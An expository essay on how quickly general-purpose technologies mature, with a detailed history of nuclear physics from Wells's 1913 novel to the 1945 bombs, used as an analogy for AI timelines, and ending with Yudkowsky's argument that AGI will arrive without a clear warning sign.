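# How fast new general-purpose technologies mature: nuclear technology from 1913 to 1945 and other historical analogies for AI

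## What it means for a technology to mature

A general-purpose technology is one that people use across most of the economy, that keeps improving, and that prompts further inventions in the fields that use it. Steam power, electricity and computing are the usual examples. Economic historians have long disagreed about how quickly such technologies arrive, and people who forecast the future of artificial intelligence (AI) now draw on both sides of that debate. Two frequently cited cases are nuclear technology, which went from speculation in 1913 to a working bomb in 1945, and electricity, which took about forty years to raise factory output. The two spans are similar in length, but the first ends with a working device and the second with a change in how much an economy produced. Whether either case is a useful guide to AI depends on what "mature" means and which past technologies make a fair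 comparison.

### Three tests for a general-purpose technology

The standard definition of a general-purpose technology comes from a 1995 paper by the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg. *General Purpose Technologies* (Jovanovic and Rousseau, 2005) restates its three tests in plain terms: the technology should spread to most sectors, get better over time so that its users' costs keep falling, and make new products and processes easier to invent. Almost any technology does a little of each, so general-purpose technologies differ from others in degree. *A New Industrial Revolution?* (Kishtainy, 2025) gives the contrasting example of a better bread oven, which makes bakers more effective but does little for anyone else.

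Electricity clearly meets these tests. In 1894 it supplied about one percent of the horsepower in the median American manufacturing industry. By 1929, according to Jovanovic and Rousseau, nearly 70 percent of households had a connection, and electricity's share of horsepower in the median industry was only slightly lower. The price of electricity fell about tenfold relative to other consumer prices over the twentieth century. Patents per person rose sharply between 1900 and 1930, which fits the third test, though changes in patent law also affect patent counts.

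Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey give a stricter definition in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*. They list six characteristics, and the one that excludes most candidates is that a general-purpose technology has no close substitutes. Without electricity, a fast mail service could partly replace the telephone, but nothing could replace the computer. They also keep economic effects out of the definition, and they criticise Jovanovic and Rousseau for including a "protracted aggregate impact". Their example is lasers, which hospitals, shops and astronomers all use, but which fitted so easily into the existing economy that they caused no great upheaval. If only technologies with large measured effects counted as general-purpose, nobody could use the category to find out how often, or how soon, large effects follow.

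Nuclear technology is harder to classify. Ruttan (2006), in *Is War Necessary for Economic Growth?*, counts nuclear power among six general-purpose technologies that American military spending helped to create, alongside aircraft, computers, semiconductors, the internet and the space industries. But the history he describes doesn't fit that label well. Experimentation with reactor designs had ended by the mid-1960s, and safety, health and environmental concerns stopped the expansion of American nuclear capacity by the end of the 1970s. Ruttan remarks that utilities assumed a reactor was just another way to boil water. They were partly right, and since coal and gas can boil water too, nuclear power does poorly on the substitutes test. The bomb arguably had no close substitute, but it had only one use.

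Esposito and Zhang (2026) conclude in *AI and the Two Margins of Work* that AI passes all three tests. As evidence of breadth, they cite an estimate that about 80 percent of American workers could have at least a tenth of their tasks affected by language models. That is a projection, but actual use is now wide as well. By the second quarter of 2026, 45 percent of employed American adults used generative AI for their jobs, and by October, 24 percent of businesses with employees used AI. *AI and the Economy* (2026) also concludes that AI passes all three tests, and cites complementary inventions in medicine, finance and scientific research. The numerical evidence for the third test is weaker. Esposito and Zhang report studies in which company formation rose by 10 to 20 percent in the industries where AI helps most with starting a firm, but company formation is at best a proxy for invention.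 Some uncertainty about whether a technology qualifies is normal. Bekar and colleagues observe that the electronic computer was clearly not a general-purpose technology in 1950 and clearly was one in 1990, and that no particular date marks the change.

### From discovery to economic effect

A technology can "arrive" at any of six stages: scientists discover an effect, someone proposes a use for it, engineers build a first working device, a firm makes a first sale, use becomes widespread, or the effects appear in economic statistics such as output per hour of work.

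The gaps between these stages vary widely. Physicists established in the late 1870s that light produces an electric current in selenium, but Bell Laboratories did not build a practical silicon solar cell until 1954. A year later it was powering telephone lines in Georgia with solar modules, yet Gross, Hanna and colleagues, in *How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take?*, count 37 years from the 1954 cell to the commercial supply of solar power to the grid in Germany. The ARPANET, the internet's military-funded predecessor, had a very successful public demonstration in 1972, but by Ruttan's account it took a quarter of a century to solve the technical and institutional problems of turning it into a network that everyone could use.

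The order isn't fixed either. People speculated about atomic bombs 25 years before anyone discovered that a uranium nucleus could split. Research also continues long after the first sale, as Gross and colleagues stress, so a widely used product may have little in common with the version first sold.

Researchers do not agree on what level of adoption counts as "wide use." Gross and colleagues found definitions ranging from 1 percent of the world's energy supply to 50 percent of potential users. They chose 20 percent of the technology's peak use but conceded that 15 or even 50 percent would have been defensible.

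The last stage can come long after the others. American productivity growth fell as electrification arrived in the 1890s, and Jovanovic and Rousseau find that it began to rise only after 1915. Ruttan thinks this is typical: a general-purpose technology often has no measurable effect on productivity until it is close to maturity. He means maturity in an engineer's sense, the point at which each further gain in performance takes more and more effort. Coal-fired power stations reached that point around 1960, some eighty years after Thomas Edison's first commercial system. The number of years electricity took to "mature" therefore differs by decades depending on whether the word refers to a power station, a wired country, a rise in productivity or the end of easy improvement.

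On this scale AI is somewhere in the fifth stage. Esposito and Zhang date its breakthrough to 2012, with the image-recognition program AlexNet; its first usable product to 2019, with the text generator GPT-2; and its mass standard to 2022, with ChatGPT. GPT-2 is a debatable choice, since few people outside research ever used it. Esposito and Zhang also examined American payrolls through the first quarter of 2026 and found no noticeable difference in the rate of job growth or loss between industries more and less exposed to language models. They caution that a slowly building effect and no effect would look the same in payroll data this early.

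### The S-curve

Diffusion, the spread of a technology among its potential users, tends to follow an S-shaped curve. Adoption grows slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again when few potential users remain.

Suppose 10 of a country's 1,000 factories have electric motors, and the ratio of factories with motors to factories without doubles every three years. The ratio starts at 10 to 990, and the number of factories with motors then grows as follows.

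| Year | Factories with motors | Added in the previous three years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | – |
| 3 | 20 | 10 |
| 6 | 39 | 19 |
| 9 | 75 | 36 |
| 12 | 139 | 64 |
| 15 | 244 | 105 |
| 18 | 393 | 149 |
| 21 | 564 | 171 |
| 24 | 721 | 157 |
| 27 | 838 | 117 |
| 30 | 912 | 74 |

The underlying process stays the same over the thirty years, but it looks very different depending on when it is observed. In year 9, a sceptic can say that more than nine factories in ten have ignored the motor. An enthusiast in the same year can see that the count has almost doubled every three years and predict from this trend that every factory will have converted by year 21, when 564 will have. The choice of threshold matters just as much, since this technology reaches wide use in about 14 years by a 20 percent standard and 29 years by a 90 percent standard.

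Economists have more than one explanation for the shape of the adoption curve. In what Gross and colleagues call the epidemic model, firms adopt a technology when they hear about it from firms that already have it. In the probit model, all firms may know about the technology, but they differ in aims and skills, so it becomes worth buying for some long before others. Faster communication should speed up adoption in the epidemic model, but it would do little to hurry a firm that already knows about the technology and has good reason to wait. Electrification somewhat resembled the probit model. Printing works moved well ahead, other industries followed at their own pace, and the laggards had only partly caught up when adoption levelled off around 1929.

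### Inside view and outside view

A couple planning to build their own house allow one month for the foundations, two for the frame, two for wiring and plumbing, and two for finishing, so they expect to move in after seven months. This forecast is an inside view because it is based on the details of their own plan. To take an outside view, they would instead ask how long such houses usually take to build. The past cases they consult are the reference class, and the base rate is how often or how fast something happened within that class.

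According to the National Association of Home Builders' *Single-Family Home Construction Time Declines in 2025* (2026), the average new single-family house in the United States took 8.8 months from permit to completion, so the couple's plan looks a little optimistic. But houses that owners built for themselves took 14.3 months, against 7.4 for those built for sale. If the couple use owner-built houses, the class that resembles their case most, the average is about twice as long as they plan. They could narrow the class further by region or size. Houses in New England averaged 13.5 months, and those over 6,000 square feet averaged 16.3. A narrower class is more like their own case but contains fewer houses, and no rule settles where to stop. The averages also leave out houses that were never finished.

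That catch can be the most important part. In *Beware the 'inside view'*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who coined the two terms with Amos Tversky, recalls a team he assembled in the 1970s to write a school textbook on decision making. After a year's work, its members privately estimated that they needed another one and a half to two and a half years. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert, whose own estimate was in that range, how similar teams had fared. The expert said that about 40 percent had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The book took eight more years, and the ministry that had wanted it never used it.

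Kahneman himself calls the accuracy of the second forecast a fluke. His more general argument for the outside view is that a base rate gives forecasters a starting point, which they then adjust for what they know about the particular case. The reference class must be "properly chosen", which is manageable for houses because there are hundreds of thousands of them and they resemble one another. For AI, choosing the class may be the main difficulty. The class could be general-purpose technologies, of which history offers perhaps a couple of dozen on a generous count and three on a strict one. It could also be all successful inventions, all promising inventions including those that failed, or large state projects like the one that built the bomb. The inside view draws on evidence specific to AI, such as measured trends in capability and the known obstacles to adoption. A large part of the dispute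 is about how far that evidence should move a forecast away from any base rate.

### Four answers, and what turns on them

This history has led to four views of how quickly AI might mature. The first is that three decades can be enough, since nuclear technology went from speculation to a working weapon in that time. The second is that general-purpose technologies need generations, because firms and institutions must reorganise around them before the gains appear. The third is that no single precedent deserves much weight, so forecasters should consider the full range of timelines across many technologies. The fourth is that AI will not follow earlier timetables, because it can do some of the inventing and adapting that people previously had to do.

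How long societies have to prepare for a technology depends on which stage of its development matters, and that depends on what they are preparing for. If a single working system is enough to cause harm, the danger begins with the first device. The atomic bomb, for example, could destroy a city before the technology had spread. Effects on employment depend much more on the slope of the S-curve. Esposito and Zhang model an economy in which AI becomes 50 percent more efficient and new projects become easier to start. When the efficiency gain arrives all at once, paid hours of work fall by 4.6 percent immediately and take about three years to recover. When the same gain is spread over seven years, hours never fall more than about a quarter of a percent below their starting level. A government could learn how to handle the gradual change while it was happening, but it would need retraining schemes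 and unemployment insurance in place before the sudden one.

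## How nuclear physics led to the atomic bomb, 1913 to 1945

The atomic bomb came out of three decades of research into the nucleus, the small dense core of the atom. For the first 25 years, hardly anyone doing that research thought a weapon was possible. In December 1938, chemists in Berlin found that uranium nuclei can split, and the first bomb exploded six years and seven months later.

### What physicists knew in 1913

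Henri Becquerel discovered in 1896 that uranium salts give off penetrating rays without sunlight or any other outside energy. A few years later, Ernest Rutherford and Frederick Soddy in Montreal explained that the rays came from atoms turning into atoms of other elements and releasing energy. In 1904, Rutherford wrote of "an enormous store of latent energy" in radioactive atoms (quoted in Cartwright, 2024, *Splitting the atom before the atom had been split*).

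Rutherford concluded in 1911 that nearly all of an atom's mass sits in a tiny, positively charged nucleus. In 1913, Niels Bohr published a model in which the electrons around the nucleus account for an atom's chemistry and the light it emits, which left the nucleus as the source of radioactivity. The same year, Soddy proposed that one element can exist in several forms, which he called isotopes, with the same chemistry but different weights. Isotopes had no practical importance at the time, but thirty years later separating two isotopes of uranium was one of the hardest parts of making a bomb.

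In 1913, nobody could speed up radioactive decay. Half of a sample of radium decays in about 1,600 years, and half of a sample of uranium in about 4.5 billion. Heating or compressing the material did not change the rate.

This history starts in 1913 because H. G. Wells wrote his novel *The World Set Free* that year. It was published in 1914, a few months before the First World War. Wells dedicated it to Soddy's popular book *The Interpretation of Radium* and acknowledged that long passages came from its eleventh chapter. In an early scene, a professor shows his audience a bottle containing 14 ounces of uranium. He tells them that if somebody could make its atoms release their energy at once, they would yield at least as much as burning 160 tons of coal. The estimate was good, since modern figures for uranium decaying all the way to lead are less than twice as high.

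In the novel, a chemist first breaks up atoms artificially in 1933, and in 1956 airmen drop "atomic bombs" on the capitals of Europe. Wells correctly predicted that people would learn to release nuclear energy on purpose and that one aircraft could carry enough of it to wreck a city. He also correctly predicted that an artificial element could serve as the explosive and that the ground would stay radioactive after an explosion.

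Wells's fictional bombs work very differently from real ones. Each is a two-foot ball of an invented element, Carolinum, which an airman arms with his teeth and heaves over the side of his aircraft. A trigger substance starts the surface breaking down, the breakdown releases more of the trigger, and the reaction spreads inward. This faintly resembles a chain reaction, but it is very slow. Carolinum releases half its remaining energy every seventeen days, so the bomb melts into the ground and erupts like a small volcano for weeks or years. A real atomic bomb releases its energy in about a millionth of a second. Wells had extrapolated from the radioactive decay of radium, the only sort of nuclear energy anyone then knew about. Gizmodo's *What H.G. Wells Got Wrong When He Predicted the Atomic Bomb* covers a talk by the physicist Lawrence Krauss, who pointed out that Wells was also wrong to expect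 the bombs to unite the world.

The novel was not a forecast of timing either. In a preface added in 1921, Wells explained that he had set the war later partly to give the chemists time, and remarked that 1956 "or for that matter 2056" might be soon enough. Other novelists used the same idea, including Karel Čapek in 1922 and 1924. They guessed correctly what was possible but had no idea how anyone would do it.

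### The neutron and Szilard's search

Rutherford produced the first artificial nuclear reaction in 1919 by firing alpha particles (helium nuclei) at nitrogen. This was hopeless as a source of energy, because alpha particles and nuclei are both positively charged and repel each other. Nearly every shot misses, and the misses use far more energy than the few hits release. In 1932 James Chadwick, in Rutherford's laboratory at Cambridge, discovered the neutron, which is about as heavy as a proton but has no charge. Nuclei do not repel it, so even a slow neutron can enter one.

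Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had left Germany when the Nazis took power, recalled in *Reminiscences* (1968) that he read Wells's novel in 1932 and took it for fiction. In September 1933 he read in a newspaper that Rutherford had dismissed industrial atomic power as "moonshine", and he began thinking about the question as he walked around London. While crossing Southampton Row, he realized that if some element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, those two could release four, the four could release eight, and a large enough lump would keep the process going by itself. According to the BBC's *A Point of View*, Szilard told one version of this story in which the idea came to him on the day of the newspaper report, and another in which it came after weeks of fretting.

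A chain reaction needs a large lump of material because neutrons escape through the surface. As a sphere grows, its volume increases faster than its surface, so a smaller share of the neutrons escape. Above a certain mass, called the critical mass, enough neutrons stay inside to sustain the reaction. Szilard set this out in a British patent application in the spring of 1934, and later assigned the patent to the Admiralty to keep it secret.

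Szilard still needed an element that could sustain a chain reaction. His first candidate was beryllium. According to the published tables, a beryllium nucleus weighed more than the two helium nuclei and the neutron it could break into. Breaking it should therefore release energy, and Szilard thought a passing neutron might set it off. But Hans Bethe later found that the accepted mass of helium was wrong, and beryllium is in fact stable. Szilard also proposed having someone test all 92 elements, but he could not interest other physicists. One of them told him he would have no luck with such fantastic ideas in England.

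Szilard's 1934 patent application named uranium and thorium as elements heavy enough to break up and release energy. That same year, Enrico Fermi bombarded uranium with neutrons in Rome. He obtained new radioactive substances and took them for elements 93 and 94, heavier than any in nature, but some of them were fragments of split uranium. The German chemist Ida Noddack suggested in 1934 that the nucleus might have broken into several large pieces, but, as *Nuclear fission and fusion in a random-walk model* (2022) notes, nobody pursued the idea. Fermi had already produced the reaction Szilard was looking for, and physicists misinterpreted it for more than four years.

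Szilard's last candidate was indium, and in 1938 he concluded that it would not work either, so on 21 December he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent. That same week, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin were finding barium in uranium that they had bombarded with neutrons.

Szilard foresaw the chain reaction, describing the mechanism, the critical mass and the danger five years before anyone knew of a nucleus that could sustain one. Hahn and Strassmann discovered fission by accident, while looking for elements heavier than uranium. The date of the discovery was also partly an accident, because it was possible with the equipment of 1934. If a chemist in Rome had been more suspicious of the results there, the whole sequence might have happened four years earlier, moving it into peacetime.

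### Fission and the extra neutrons

Barium is element 56 and uranium is element 92, so no small chipping of the nucleus could turn one into the other. Hahn wrote to his former collaborator Lise Meitner, who had fled to Sweden. She and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out the explanation over Christmas. A large nucleus behaves somewhat like a drop of liquid. An extra neutron sets it wobbling, and if it stretches far enough, the electrical repulsion between its two ends drives them apart. Nagamiya (2026), in *The Atomic Bomb*, gives a typical case:

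neutron + uranium-235 → barium-144 + krypton-89 + 3 neutrons

When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, the pieces weigh slightly less than the original nucleus and neutron. The missing mass appears as about 200 million electronvolts of energy, compared with a few electronvolts from burning a molecule of ordinary fuel.

The three neutrons on the right-hand side of the equation mattered more than the energy. Heavy nuclei contain proportionally more neutrons than medium-sized ones, so the fragments of a uranium nucleus have too many, and some come loose. Szilard, by now in New York, guessed this as soon as he heard the news. He borrowed $2,000, rented a gram of radium and sent to England for a block of beryllium. Five years earlier, during the failed search, he and T. A. Chalmers had found that gamma rays from radium knock neutrons out of beryllium, as *Radioactivity Induced by Neutrons* describes.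 These neutrons are slow, so they were easy to tell from the fast ones that fission would produce. On 3 March 1939 Szilard and Walter Zinn put uranium next to the source at Columbia University and saw the fast neutrons within an afternoon. Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris published the same finding that month, and after that any competent physicist could see that a chain reaction might be possible. Each fission turned out to release about 2.5 neutrons on average.

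Bohr explained why natural uranium nevertheless doesn't explode. It is 99.3 percent uranium-238 and 0.7 percent uranium-235. A neutron of any speed can split uranium-235, but only a very fast one can split uranium-238, which tends to absorb slower neutrons without splitting. In a block of natural uranium, most neutrons from fission lose speed in collisions, and uranium-238 then absorbs them.

### The arithmetic of a chain reaction

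Physicists summarise all this in the multiplication factor, k, which is the average number of neutrons from each fission that cause another fission. Absorption and escape both lower it. If k is below 1 the reaction dies out, at exactly 1 it holds steady, and above 1 it grows. Small differences in k have very large effects after a few dozen generations. The following figures are for a chain that starts with a single fission.

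| k | Fissions in the 80th generation |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.45 |
| 1.0006 | 1.05 |
| 1.1 | about 2,000 |
| 1.5 | about 120 trillion |
| 2 | about 1.2 trillion trillion |

With k = 2, the eightieth generation splits 2⁸⁰ nuclei, or about 1.2 × 10²⁴, and all the earlier generations together split about as many. The total is about 940 grams of uranium-235, which releases as much energy as roughly 18,000 tons of TNT. The Hiroshima bomb came close to these figures: according to Nagamiya, 1.38 percent of its roughly 64 kilograms of uranium split, and the yield was about 15,000 tons.

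A chain reaction in uranium-235 is extremely fast. *Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project and Comparison to Today's ENDF Data* (Chadwick, 2021) gives 17 centimetres as the average distance a neutron travels in uranium-235 before causing a fission. A fission neutron covers that distance in about ten billionths of a second, so eighty generations of fissions take less than a millionth of a second.

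Doubling also means that nearly all the energy comes at the end. After seventy generations the chain has released only a thousandth of the total, equal to about 18 tons of TNT, and the last ten generations supply the rest. But the first thousandth is enough to heat the metal and start blowing it apart. As the metal expands, more neutrons escape and k falls, which is why most of the uranium in the Hiroshima bomb never split. A bomb's designer therefore has to assemble the material quickly and hold it together for a few more generations.

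### The Frisch–Peierls memorandum and the MAUD report

By early 1940 Frisch was in Birmingham, as was Rudolf Peierls, another refugee. Peierls had published a formula for critical mass in 1939 but had not put numbers into it. Around February, Frisch asked him what would happen in a large piece of pure uranium-235. In March the two men wrote to the British government that such a piece would make a "super-bomb".

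The *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum* (March 1940) began by ruling out the designs that other physicists had been discussing. Mixing uranium with water slows the neutrons and makes them more effective, but each neutron then takes about a ten-thousandth of a second to reach its next nucleus. The material would therefore fly apart long before the reaction had gone far, with no more force than an ordinary explosive. Fast neutrons can also split uranium-235, so a bomb made of the pure isotope would not need to slow them.

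Frisch and Peierls estimated the critical mass in only a few steps. They assumed a density of 15 grams per cubic centimetre and a fission cross-section (the effective target area a nucleus presents to a neutron) of 10⁻²³ square centimetres. With these values, a neutron travels an average of 2.6 centimetres before causing a fission. With 2.3 neutrons per fission and no scattering, the critical radius is 0.8 times that distance, or 2.1 centimetres. A sphere of that size weighs about 600 grams.

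The true figure is about 46 kilograms, more than seventy times as much. Mark Chadwick explains that the assumed cross-section was about eight times too large, apparently because of a Paris measurement that covered all collisions with uranium, not only those that cause fission. Frisch and Peierls seem to have overlooked an American measurement that pointed to a much smaller value. *Frisch's likely path to the 2.1 cm critical radius* (2026) identifies a second wrong assumption, the neglect of scattering, which physicists already knew to be large. Neglecting scattering raised the estimate, partly offsetting the cross-section error. With the modern cross-section and density but still no scattering, the memorandum's method gives roughly 190 kilograms, four times too high. Scattering keeps neutrons inside the metal longer, which brings the figure down to 46.

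*Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024) judges the memorandum's analysis fundamentally sound, which seems right except for its estimate of the critical mass. Frisch and Peierls had the correct isotope and the correct kind of neutron, and they saw that the bomb must consist of separate pieces that come together very fast. They also warned of the radioactivity it would spread. None of this was obvious from the published physics. *Predictions of critical radii for reactors and bombs 1939–45* (2025) counts at least seven attempts to calculate critical sizes in those years. One was by Werner Heisenberg, a leading figure in the German uranium project. He worked on reactors throughout the war and apparently made no bomb calculation until August 1945.

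The error may have helped the case for a bomb at first, since 600 grams sounded feasible in 1940 and 46 kilograms might not have, but the British soon stopped relying on the low estimate. The government set up a group of scientists, the MAUD Committee, to investigate. James Chadwick, one of its members, realised that the estimate was too low and started new measurements at Liverpool. By the summer of 1941 the committee thought 9 kilograms most likely and 43 kilograms the pessimistic case, and it still recommended going ahead.

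The MAUD Committee (1941) wrote that it had begun "with more skepticism than belief". It now expected a bomb with about 11 kilograms of uranium-235 to equal 1,800 tons of TNT. It proposed to extract the isotope by gaseous diffusion and to fire the two halves of the bomb together in a gun. The committee acknowledged that nobody could test the principle on a small scale, because anything below the critical mass would not explode. It passed on an estimate from industry that the material for the first bomb could be ready by the end of 1943 if no major and entirely unforeseen difficulty arose. This was an inside view in the sense of the previous section. Enough uranium for a bomb was not ready until the summer of 1945, so the work took four years instead of about two and a half.

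The British report had its greatest effect in the United States. In August 1939 Albert Einstein had signed a letter to President Roosevelt that Szilard had drafted, but its first result was a $6,000 grant for uranium and graphite. American researchers worked mostly on power, not weapons, until a draft of the British report reached Washington in July 1941. By November a committee of the National Academy of Sciences (1941) had told the president that fission bombs might dominate military action within a few years. The Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the bomb, began in August 1942.

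The critical mass remained uncertain well after that. The estimates below are for a bare sphere of uranium-235 and come from Mark Chadwick.

| Date | Source of the estimate | Kilograms |
|---|---|---|
| March 1940 | Frisch and Peierls | 0.6 |
| Summer 1941 | MAUD Committee | 9 (pessimistic case 43) |
| November 1941 | National Academy of Sciences | 2 to 100 |
| February 1942 | Gregory Breit and Robert Oppenheimer | 5 |
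| April 1943 | Oppenheimer, at Los Alamos | 60 |
| Today | Computer simulation | 46 |

Even the 1943 figure was accurate partly by luck, because the Los Alamos physicists assumed too large a cross-section and too few neutrons per fission, and the two errors largely cancelled. The government had therefore committed itself to enormous factories when its best experts could not estimate, to within a factor of fifty, how much material a bomb would need.

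### The Chicago pile

No one had yet shown that a chain reaction would work. Fermi, who had left Italy for the United States at the end of 1938, set out to produce a slow, controllable one by placing lumps of natural uranium in a large stack, or "pile", of graphite. Neutrons from one lump bounce off carbon atoms until they are slow and then enter another lump. Slow neutrons split uranium-235 so readily that the 0.7 percent found in natural uranium is enough to sustain a chain reaction. Because the neutrons slow down mostly in the graphite, fewer of them meet uranium-238 at the intermediate speeds at which it absorbs them best.

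The pile had very few neutrons to spare. Fermi (1952), in *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction*, thought that getting large amounts of sufficiently pure uranium and graphite was probably the greatest single difficulty, since small traces of other elements can absorb the spare neutrons. His group also built the pile inside a tent of rubberised balloon cloth so that they could pump out the air if it absorbed too many neutrons, but they never had to.

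They built the pile layer by layer and measured the neutrons as they went. A strip of indium foil near the centre registered 42 counts a minute at the fifteenth layer, 470 at the thirty-sixth and 4,400 at the fifty-first. Fermi could calculate from these counts that the pile would become critical at about the fifty-sixth layer. The builders stopped at the fifty-seventh, well short of the rough sphere they had planned. Smyth points out in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official American account, that the pile's becoming critical so early meant the earlier test measurements had been too pessimistic.

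On 2 December 1942 the group withdrew the last of the cadmium strips, which had held the reaction down by absorbing neutrons. The multiplication factor rose to about 1.0006, and the reaction's intensity began to double every minute. Fermi let the power climb to half a watt, less than a torch bulb uses, before the safety rods dropped in. Ten days later he ran the pile at about 200 watts and went no higher, because no shielding protected people outside the building.

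At a multiplication factor (k) of 1.0006, the reaction takes about 1,150 generations to double. A generation in a graphite pile lasts roughly a thousandth of a second, so one would expect the reaction to double every second or so, which would make it hard to control by moving a rod by hand. Fermi instead measured a doubling time of a minute, because a little under 1 percent of fission neutrons emerge late, seconds or even a minute after the split, as the fragments decay. Without these late neutrons, k would have been about 0.994 and the reaction would have died out, so the pile could grow only at the pace they set. Controlling a reactor would have been far harder without this natural delay.

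### Two explosives and a change of design

A bomb needed nearly pure fissile material, and there were two ways to get it. One was to separate uranium-235 from uranium-238. The two isotopes behave alike chemically, so any method has to exploit the difference in their weight, which is about 1 percent. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, one plant turned uranium into a beam of charged atoms and bent it with magnets, so that the lighter atoms followed a tighter curve into a separate collector. Another pumped a gaseous uranium compound through barriers full of microscopic holes, which the lighter molecules pass through slightly more often. Even a perfect barrier raises the ratio of light to heavy molecules by only 0.43 percent, so going from natural uranium to 90 percent uranium-235 by this method alone takes more than 1,600 barriers in a row.

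Frisch and Peierls had favored a third method, thermal diffusion, and envisioned about 100,000 tubes, each the size of a glass laboratory apparatus, producing 100 grams a day. Oak Ridge eventually used thermal diffusion, but only to prepare slightly enriched material for the other plants. Nagamiya writes that the uranium was 80 to 89 percent pure by the spring of 1945.

The second route was plutonium. When uranium-238 absorbs a neutron it becomes uranium-239, which decays within days into neptunium and then into plutonium-239. Before physicists had any plutonium, they predicted that it would make an explosive. Mark Chadwick traces the idea to scientists in the United States, Britain and Germany, who all reasoned from the theory of fission that Bohr and John Wheeler had published in 1939. In December 1940, the month a Berkeley group first made plutonium, Egon Bretscher and Norman Feather in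 Cambridge wrote that its critical radius would probably be smaller than that of uranium-235. They were right, and the critical mass of a bare sphere of plutonium is only about 10 kilograms. Because plutonium is a different element from uranium, ordinary chemistry can separate the two.

In 1942 the world's largest purified sample of plutonium weighed about two millionths of a gram, and a bomb would need about three billion times as much. The Chicago pile showed that a much larger reactor of the same general kind could produce enough. The government built such reactors at Hanford in Washington State. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), negotiations over production reactors were already under way when the Chicago pile first ran.

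Los Alamos, the weapons laboratory in New Mexico, planned to use a gun design for both uranium and plutonium, firing one piece of the material into another. In April 1944 Emilio Segrè's group there found that this would not work for plutonium. In a reactor, some plutonium-239 absorbs another neutron and becomes plutonium-240, which often splits spontaneously. The neutrons it releases would start the chain reaction while the two pieces were still coming together, and the bomb would blow itself apart with only a small explosion. Earlier samples had not revealed the problem because they came from particle accelerators and contained much less plutonium-240. The MAUD Committee's forecast had excluded unforeseen difficulties of this kind, though the committee had proposed a uranium bomb, not a plutonium one.

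The laboratory turned to implosion, which until then had been a side project. In an implosion bomb, a shell of shaped explosives squeezes a ball of plutonium evenly from all sides. Compression brings the nuclei closer together, so a neutron travels a shorter distance before it hits one and is less likely to escape. The critical mass falls with the square of the density, so raising the density by half cuts the critical mass of a bare sphere from 10 kilograms to about 4.5. A 6-kilogram ball that is harmless at normal density can then explode. Implosion also brings the plutonium to a critical state much faster than a gun that fires one piece into another, before stray neutrons can start the chain reaction too early.

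The physicists could not tell from theory whether the explosives would squeeze the plutonium evenly enough, so they used some of the project's scarce plutonium for a test. On 16 July 1945, at the Trinity site in the New Mexico desert, the implosion device exploded with the force of about 20,000 tons of TNT. They did not test the uranium bomb, because they had enough enriched uranium for only one and trusted the gun design. The uranium bomb destroyed Hiroshima on 6 August. A plutonium bomb like the one at Trinity destroyed much of Nagasaki three days later.

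### How the pace changed

Nearly 26 of the 32 years passed before the discovery of fission. The neutron was discovered 19 years after Wells wrote his manuscript, and fission nearly seven years after that. Physicists then took less than three months to find that fission releases extra neutrons. The Frisch–Peierls memorandum followed a year later, the Chicago pile 33 months after the memorandum, and the Trinity test 31 months after the pile.

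Money and the war account for part of the acceleration, but the work had also changed. Before December 1938, a large budget could not have been spent sensibly, because nobody knew which material or reaction to use. Szilard's plan to test every element was probably the best available, but it might well have missed fission too, since he was looking for extra neutrons and several good laboratories had already misread Fermi's uranium results. After fission was discovered, Frisch and Peierls could describe a workable bomb in a few pages, using a formula and some poor measurements. The remaining work was very hard and brought bad surprises, such as the one that forced the switch to implosion, but most of it consisted of problems that people could state, divide up and work on at the same time.

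How long the bomb took to develop also depends on the starting point. It took 49 years from Becquerel's discovery of radioactivity, 32 from Wells's novel, about 12 from Szilard's idea of a chain reaction, and under 7 from the discovery of fission. The serious American effort, from the founding of the Manhattan Project to the Trinity test, lasted just under 3 years. The 1913 date marks when a well-informed writer could imagine the weapon, 20 years before anyone had a mechanism for it and 25 years before anyone had a suitable material.

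## The case that three decades can be enough

Leo Szilard was 35 when he thought of a nuclear chain reaction and 47 when a bomb that used one destroyed Hiroshima. Wernher von Braun was 30 when the V-2 missile he had helped design first flew successfully, and 57 when his Saturn V rocket sent men to the Moon. People who think AI could mature within three decades cite careers like these to argue that a technology can go from speculation to changing the world within one working life, and that the leading experts may not see it coming even a few years ahead. If they are right, the public can take little reassurance from an expert who says that human-level AI is fifty years off.

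### Smoke without an alarm

The best-known version of the argument is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do virtually any intellectual task as well as a person. Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI since the 2000s, wrote it in response to people who thought it was too early to work on making AGI safe.

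Yudkowsky starts from a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill in a questionnaire while smoke seeped into the room. Students reacted 75 percent of the time when they were alone, but only 10 percent of the time when they sat with two actors who pretended not to care. Yudkowsky thinks people hesitate because they are afraid of looking foolish, not because they doubt there is a fire. A fire alarm removes that fear, even though most alarms are false, because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. He expects many signs that AGI is close, but no equivalent of a fire alarm. Every sign will be open to dispute, so anyone who waits for agreement before preparing will wait too long.

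Yudkowsky argues from history that major inventions often seem decades away five years before they arrive, sometimes even to the people who go on to make them. He cites Wilbur Wright in 1901 and Enrico Fermi in 1939, and gives several reasons to expect such mistakes. Not knowing how to do something feels the same whether it is fifty years away or two. Progress also depends on what the best-informed people know, while everyone else judges by what they know themselves. In November 1942, a physicist with no link to Fermi's group had much the same grounds for doubt as in 1939, even though the group was already building the pile in a Chicago squash court. Experts also judge how hard a problem is by the tools they have now. Yudkowsky estimated that in machine learning, one graduate student could do in a week what the whole field could barely do five years earlier.

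He also doubted that confident forecasts rested on any model of progress. At a conference where most of a panel of famous researchers agreed that AGI was very far off, he asked the panel to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One said that no robot would empty a dishwasher without breaking anything. The other said that no program would reach 80 or 90 percent on Winograd schemas, which test whether a reader can tell what "it" refers to in a sentence like "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big." The Winograd forecast held, but language models reached 90 percent in 2019, soon after the two years ended.

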